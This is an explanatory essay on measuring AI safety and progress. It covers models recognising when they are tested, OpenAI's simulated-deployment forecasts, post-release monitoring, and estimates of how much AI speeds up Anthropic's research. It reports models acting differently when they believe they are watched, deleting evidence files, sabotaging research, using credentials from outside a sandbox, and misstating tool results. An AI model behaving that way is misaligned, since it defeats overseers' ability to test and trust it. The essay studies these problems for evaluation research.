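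Real trials are often not independent. One of Anthropic's test suites tempts models to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and because the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the rest as well. Similar variants also weaken the statistics. If all the variants of a scenario always turned out the same way, 3,000 clean trials would count as only three, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 63%.

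A clean result can be weakened just as much if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model takes 99% of 3,000 trials for tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 trials show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. If those are clean too, the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is 9.5%, or about 95,000 failures in a million uses.

Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

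### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.92 for people. The best score rose to 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks.

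Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer models and 746 new transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would probably hurt anyone. If four of five answers pointed to a test, the transcript was rated 0.8. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. The highest score, for Claude Opus 4.6, is close to the human score from 2025, but that score came from different transcripts.

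These scores depend on details that have little to do with the model under study. In one experiment, all six models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A collection of real conversations that included many of Claude's would therefore make tests look easier to pick out. The choice of questions also matters, since questions that worked well for one model underestimated another's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

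Li and colleagues ask a model directly whether it is being tested. They treat the result as an upper limit on how often it recognises tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Counting how often a model mentions testing unprompted gives a lower limit, because its written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time.

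Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes of these activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. As with any probe, the signal may reflect some other difference between the prompts, such as their style.

### What developers have reported

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an automated auditor, an AI model that sets up scenes and plays the other parts. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test or a trick, or refused to go along for that reason. In separate scenarios run by Britain's AI Security Institute, it made such remarks 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute directly asked it to classify situations, it did about as well as earlier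 models, so it had apparently become more likely to mention tests without getting better at recognising them.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to testing 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 deceived strategically in none of Apollo's tasks, while comparison models did so at rates of up to 12%. Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests. In another set of tests, which staged temptations, the model mentioned testing more than 80% of the time. Because the rate varies so much between tests, readers can learn little about a model from a single figure unless they know which scenarios were used.

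Li and colleagues cite a rise in such remarks from 20% to 80% during Sonnet 4.5's training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model's internal representation of "fake or suspicious content" also grew stronger.

Later models generally remarked more often that they were being tested. hugobowne reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently, so the increase may exaggerate any change in recognition. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. It found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Anthropic also noted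 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it recognised a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's output mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. They said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real settings.

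Test recognition also makes an improvement reported in the same release harder to interpret. Anthropic ran the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The model may have become better behaved, better at recognising this kind of test, or both. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, even though it voiced suspicion of being tested less often in Anthropic's tests, which is some evidence that recognition does not explain the whole improvement.

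### What happens when researchers suppress the recognition

Researchers can try to reduce a model's recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour gets worse. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recorded the network's activations on pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario." The difference between the activations for the two sentences gives a direction that roughly represents fiction. During a test, the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction. They did the same with other pairs, and with internal components that seemed to respond to suspicious content.

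| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions testing, normally | Misconduct, normally | Highest misconduct with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime scenes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the staged temptations, most of the directions produced misconduct in either none or 1% to 5% of trials. As a control, the researchers pushed the activations equally hard along ten randomly chosen components. The model then mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so the misconduct was not just an effect of disturbing the network. In the scene with the company's private techniques, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When its recognition of tests was suppressed, it deleted the files. Recognising a test may therefore affect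 the model's conduct even when the model does not mention it.

These experiments are good evidence that recognising a test contributed to the good results in some scenes. They don't measure the rate of misconduct in real use. The 8–9% is the highest result among several directions, each with only 100 trials. If the true rate were 5%, chance could easily move a result by two percentage points, so the highest result probably overstates the effect. Anthropic also adjusted the strength of the push by hand to produce the largest effect it could without garbling the output. The push may still have impaired the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual.

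Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested may also remove something useful outside tests. A bank employee can protect real customers by wondering whether an odd transfer request is a trick. When Anthropic suppressed this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated modestly more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real settings than the tests suggested, or it might detect misuse partly by considering whether a situation is a test, which it would also do in real use.

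Researchers may also fail to suppress all of a model's recognition that it is being tested. In Opus 4.6, suppression reduced the remarks about testing but had less effect on unvoiced recognition, so some of the remaining good behaviour may still have depended on that recognition. The measured rate of misbehaviour could therefore be too high or too low. Comparing models is a little more informative. Sonnet 4.5 with its recognition suppressed still misbehaved less than the ordinary Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the staged temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenes. Anthropic reasonably concluded that part of the improvement was genuine. However, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4 in some cases once researchers suppressed its recognition.

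### Tests built from real conversations

A test built from a real conversation gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI makes such tests. The researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misconduct. The researchers use the share of bad replies directly as their forecast of the rate after release.

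To compare these tests with ordinary ones, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It did the same for only 5.38% of real conversations, many of which involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that misbehaved only when it classified a conversation as real use could therefore appear almost perfect in traditional tests and still misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. The share of simulated conversations classified as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

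GPT-5.2's reasoning also included unprompted remarks about a test of its values or safety in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of the transcripts from tests designed to measure such behaviour.

Models that act through tools are harder to test this way. If a model deletes a file or sends an email in a replayed task, the tester has to supply the result. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original transcript, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them,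 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. With that accuracy, an outsider could tell common problems from rare ones but would often misjudge a small change between two models.

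### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

After each release, the researchers checked their forecasts by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They did this in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they revised their forecasts after the release but finalised them before looking at the outcomes. The table gives four of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

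| Misconduct | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

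The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as its predecessor. It also predicted that the browser trick would become rarer, but the trick was 21 times as common as forecast. Across the three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

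OpenAI's usual test of this kind uses prompts that have caused trouble before. Where the researchers could compare the two methods on such large changes, the simulated conversations predicted the right direction 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, little better than chance. Prompts chosen because they cause trouble can help find failures, but they are a poor guide to how common those failures are.

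Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least half. But developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they would have to consult both forecasts and investigate when they disagree.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations to find the source of the errors. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real product. With a perfect copy of the setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the difference it thinks was mainly responsible.

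A forecast can match the observed rate even when both are wrong, because the same AI grader produces both numbers. If the grader misses half the cases of some behaviour both before and after release, the two rates will match, but each will be half the true rate. A sample that people check independently would be a better reference. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so it may miss more deception as that reasoning becomes less informative.

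The method cannot yet reliably find very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A new kind of misconduct must be more common to be found, because somebody has to notice it. The researchers assumed that their audit of 700,000 conversations would detect a new kind once it had appeared ten times, so they could be confident of finding only kinds that occur in at least one reply in about 35,000. Developers therefore still need staged tests of rare, dangerous situations, even though models recognise these as tests more easily.

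The simulation also regenerates only one reply at a time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many serious failures develop gradually, for example when a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking steps, or when a model stores a false statement in its memory and later treats it as fact. They propose a framework but don't estimate how common such failures are. OpenAI's researchers tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not noticeably improve their forecasts, possibly because their 20 categories mostly cover faults a grader can see in a single reply.

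### Monitoring after release

Developers can find what the tests miss only by monitoring the model in use. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the US standards agency NIST reported in March 2026 that methods for this monitoring remain underdeveloped and get far less money and attention than tests before release. The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents for systems it classes as high-risk.

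There is also little evidence about how well monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live use. For chatbots and similar systems, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals, including vendors' own claims.

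When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or returns an error, but an AI model can keep giving prompt, well-formed answers while their quality declines. To detect this, an operator needs to know how the answers turned out, and that information may come late or not at all.

Suppose a model writes 100,000 changes to companies' software and 100 of them contain a security flaw, a rate of 0.1%. Programmers find 10 of the flaws within three months and 40 more over the next two years, and never find the other 50. If the developer replaces the model after three months, its record at that point shows a failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the true figure. Even after the full two years, the record will show only half the flaws, and by then the model may be several generations old. In other cases, there is no outcome to record. If a bank refuses a loan on a model's advice, nobody can learn whether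 the applicant would have repaid it.

Operators therefore use faster signals, such as complaints, users' ratings or another model's grades, but these are proxies that need checking too. Naveed and colleagues list validating such proxies as one of six priorities for future work. A developer could pay experts to examine a random sample of the 100,000 changes. Experts who caught every flaw in a sample of 5,000 would expect to find about five, enough to show that the recorded rate of 0.01% was too low. Examining only the changes that users had complained about would be cheaper but would miss the flaws that nobody had noticed.

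Incident reports share this weakness, since people can report only what they notice. The number of reports also depends on how much the model is used. If reports double while use triples, the model may have become safer, or users may have stopped bothering to report. Reports can still reveal problems that tests missed, and a few can be enough to change a judgement. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company explained in its August 2026 risk report that the change reflected greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

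The article in Issues in Science and Technology proposes that major AI tests should expire unless somebody periodically shows that they still track the behaviour they are meant to measure. It argues that every test will lose its value as developers optimize for it. This claim may be too sweeping, but an expiry date would require developers to keep making comparisons like OpenAI's. A test for misconduct that takes years to discover might have to expire before anyone could check it.

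## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so each new model can help build the next. If that help grows with every generation, new models will arrive faster and faster, and developers will have less time to check each one before using it to build the next.

The speedup is the pace of a company's research progress with AI's help divided by the pace it would have managed without AI. Nobody can observe the second pace, because the company did use AI. Measuring the speedup directly would require two identical companies, one of which gave up AI for a year.

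People can estimate how the current pace compares with the past, but this differs from how it compares with the pace without AI. Suppose a company improves its models twice as fast as it did two years ago, but would have improved them 1.2 times as fast even without AI because it hired good researchers. AI then multiplies its pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

### A safety threshold tied to the ratio

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

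In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached this point. In November, in its filing to go public, it said that it had. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It said only that it was evaluating the implications. A decision about security and monitoring therefore depends on a number that the company has to infer from proxies.

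### Asking the people who do the work

The simplest proxy is how much staff believe AI speeds up their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarizes a 2025 randomized trial that tested such beliefs, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they usually used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

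Before starting, the programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened the work by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted a 39% saving in time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The trial is valuable because it includes the missing comparison, at least for single tasks. The slowdown it found is out of date, since models have improved greatly since early 2025. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured is harder to dismiss, because better models do not obviously make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without them.

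When METR repeated the experiment, the design worked less well because programmers now expected more from AI. Some avoided the study, and others withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the study was systematically missing the tasks on which people expected AI to help most, and probably the most active AI users too. Its estimate of the speedup was therefore likely a lower bound. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have discouraged people, but METR thought higher expectations were the main cause.

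The bias can be large. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is two hours in ten, or 20%. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment covers seven tasks and measures a saving of half an hour in seven, or 7%. METR decided to change the design because the problem would get worse as models improved and fewer people were willing to work without AI.

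Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they again depend on people's impressions, and "faster" can mean more than one thing. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because people with AI take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before. Suppose a researcher used to draw two charts in two hours and now draws ten in one hour. The researcher is drawing charts ten times as fast, but if only two of the ten matter, the time saved is one hour.

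The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate of a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size and how the questions were framed.

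### Ten times faster at half the work

It is easier to measure how much code AI writes than how much it speeds up research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, but that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Both can be true because writing code is only part of research.

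Suppose a project takes 20 days, with ten spent writing code and ten spent on everything else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes one day and the project takes 11, so the overall speed-up is 20/11, or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.

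In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The slow part soon matters more than the fast part:

| Share of the work that becomes ten times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 6.9 |

The first row uses a figure from Anthropic's automation index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, for 26% of the company's measured AI research work, up from less than 1% in February. AI also collaborated on most of the remaining work, so the true speed-up may well be higher than 1.3. But the index measures how much of the work AI does, and a company could raise it by handing over tasks that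 Claude does no faster than people.

People also change how they divide their work, while the formula assumes the proportions stay fixed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. If they had previously spent half their time on work other than coding, and every project had needed a fixed mix of code and thought, their code output could at most have doubled. They must therefore have been using more code per idea, for example by trying several approaches where they used to think hard and try one.

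Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone have probably made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. In a simple economic model where output grows with the square root of the amount of code, and nothing else changes, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The result depends on how useful the extra code is. A study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches that AI agents wrote for a standard coding benchmark.

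Even an exact figure for researchers' speed would not show how much faster overall progress is, because research also needs computing power, and faster researchers do not bring more of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about eight times, and that Anthropic's own estimate implies about 40. If the staff's twelvefold figure were accurate and measured the same thing, Anthropic would have passed its threshold under the first two estimates but be far below it under the third.

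### How long a task a model can finish

Another approach is to measure what models can do. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, so that researchers know how long each one takes. Models then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>).

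Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and *b* = 1, the model succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 92% of one-hour tasks.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different tests on one scale. METR's original study combined 66 tasks that take people one to 30 seconds with others designed to take an expert eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. No single earlier test had been easy enough for the oldest models and hard enough for the newest. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the resulting time horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

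By then the test was running out of hard tasks. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the estimate depends on a few failures when a model passes nearly everything. Suppose the only tasks that still challenge a model are six that take people 20 hours each. With *b* = 1, passing three of them gives a horizon of 20 hours, passing four gives 40 and passing five gives 100. If the model passes all six, the data give no upper limit. The test therefore goes off scale for the most capable models, which people most want to measure, as the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island did during the accident.

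METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January, according to *METR Time Horizons*, but Claude Mythos soon reached about 16 hours, the top of the new range. Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that plenty of room remains if the test requires 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. A stricter threshold would keep the test useful for a while, and reliability matters in practice. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had also saturated.

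Benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and results a program can check, which much real work lacks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the tasks models complete in real work are far shorter. The 80%-success horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. These findings are a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace 12 hours of a researcher's work.

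METR has since proposed a measure closer to research itself. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had horizons between zero and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest was already highly optimized, which made further gains difficult, and stronger models have appeared since.

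### Choosing what to try

If people remain much better than AI at deciding which experiments to run, those decisions will limit the overall speed-up however fast the coding becomes. To measure this skill separately, researchers could have a model and a human expert each design experiments on the same problem, then have the same coding agent run both sets so that differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. They could then compare how much computing power each set needed to reach the same result.

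The contest to train a small language model offers a little evidence. The Decoder reports that the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many unoriginal. Two of the most active human contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so an AI that was better at choosing ideas could save a lot of work.

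AI can also make it less important to choose the right idea to test. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who credits some very promising directions to colleagues who gave Claude ten ideas at once and saw which worked. But each failed idea uses computing power, and this approach suits only questions that a short experiment can settle. When a company chooses a line of research for the next six months, it takes much longer to find out whether the choice was right.

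### How well a model predicts text

All these tests need new tasks as models improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure that doesn't need them. During pretraining, the stage before a model is made into a chatbot, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

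OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

OpenAI's record shows the loss falling much more steeply in 2026 than before, but research did not necessarily speed up by the same factor. The change looks large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mainly through later stages of training that taught them to reason. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure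 leaves this out, because reasoning before an answer does not lower the pretraining loss.

It is also unclear how much a given fall in loss matters, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Companies' losses are also hard to compare, because loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its model only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies divide text in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that the test data are limited.

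The loss is hard to use for this purpose mainly because it measures progress but not its cause. Pachocki attributes the loss's steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has helped design the most recent models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could combine many of these proxies when Anthropic invited it to examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Four METR researchers had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and records of code output, and they interviewed about 15 people. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces long extracts.

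They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. The index uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, researchers then fit two joined straight lines to the scores over time and compare their slopes. If a company's models gained 10 points a year before the join and 19 a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 for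 Anthropic since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR looked at what else had changed that might explain the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not easily explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR accepted that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

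Anthropic falls slightly short of its threshold on METR's two central figures. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before, as in the opening example, and AI would be multiplying its progress by about 1.7. In public discussion, people often confuse the question of whether Anthropic has made two years of progress in one with the question of whether AI has doubled its pace.

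METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

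Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the acceleration would help competitors speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

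That is a serious argument, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

### How fast, and because of what

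Ord has made the strongest case for a lower figure. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord puts the acceleration in the index at about 1.4. Anthropic's own account of Mythos gives this some support. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that in April the company credited the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people responsible.

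Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That gives readers some reason to trust METR's estimate, but nobody can use redacted evidence to answer Ord's objection publicly. METR's researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

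A second dispute is over whether Anthropic was partly catching up with other companies, since its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with theirs. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's early progress might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but became convinced of it. A company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster, so Epoch AI tests for acceleration on data prepared in four ways, one of which fills in the gaps between releases.

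A one-point gain on the index may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. *General capability* compares the index to an IQ scale, on which nobody can show that the step from 115 to 130 is as large as the step from 85 to 100. If the steps differ in size, a ratio of two slopes means little. The same post argues that a shared flaw in the tests could make both the index and the time horizon show an acceleration, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The tests could just as well understate an acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much, even while AI was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

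Some forecasters changed their minds considerably. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, now says he was seriously wrong. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

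The evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster on tasks that are easy to grade seems good, since even Ord's reading leaves an acceleration of 1.4. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, because it rests largely on timing, interviews and material that outsiders cannot see. Combining several proxies helps most when their errors differ, as with the thermometers on a distillation column, but most of the measurements here are biased towards clearly defined tasks whose results are easy to check.

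These measurements aren't precise enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The index also lags, because a new model's help with research appears only in the models that follow it months later. A company that waited until the whole interval was above 2 would probably act long after the true value had passed 2. Anthropic's policy avoids this by letting the threshold apply on expectation, which is sensible when the measurements are late and rough. But outsiders can't check the expectation without the evidence behind it. In November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against the policy.
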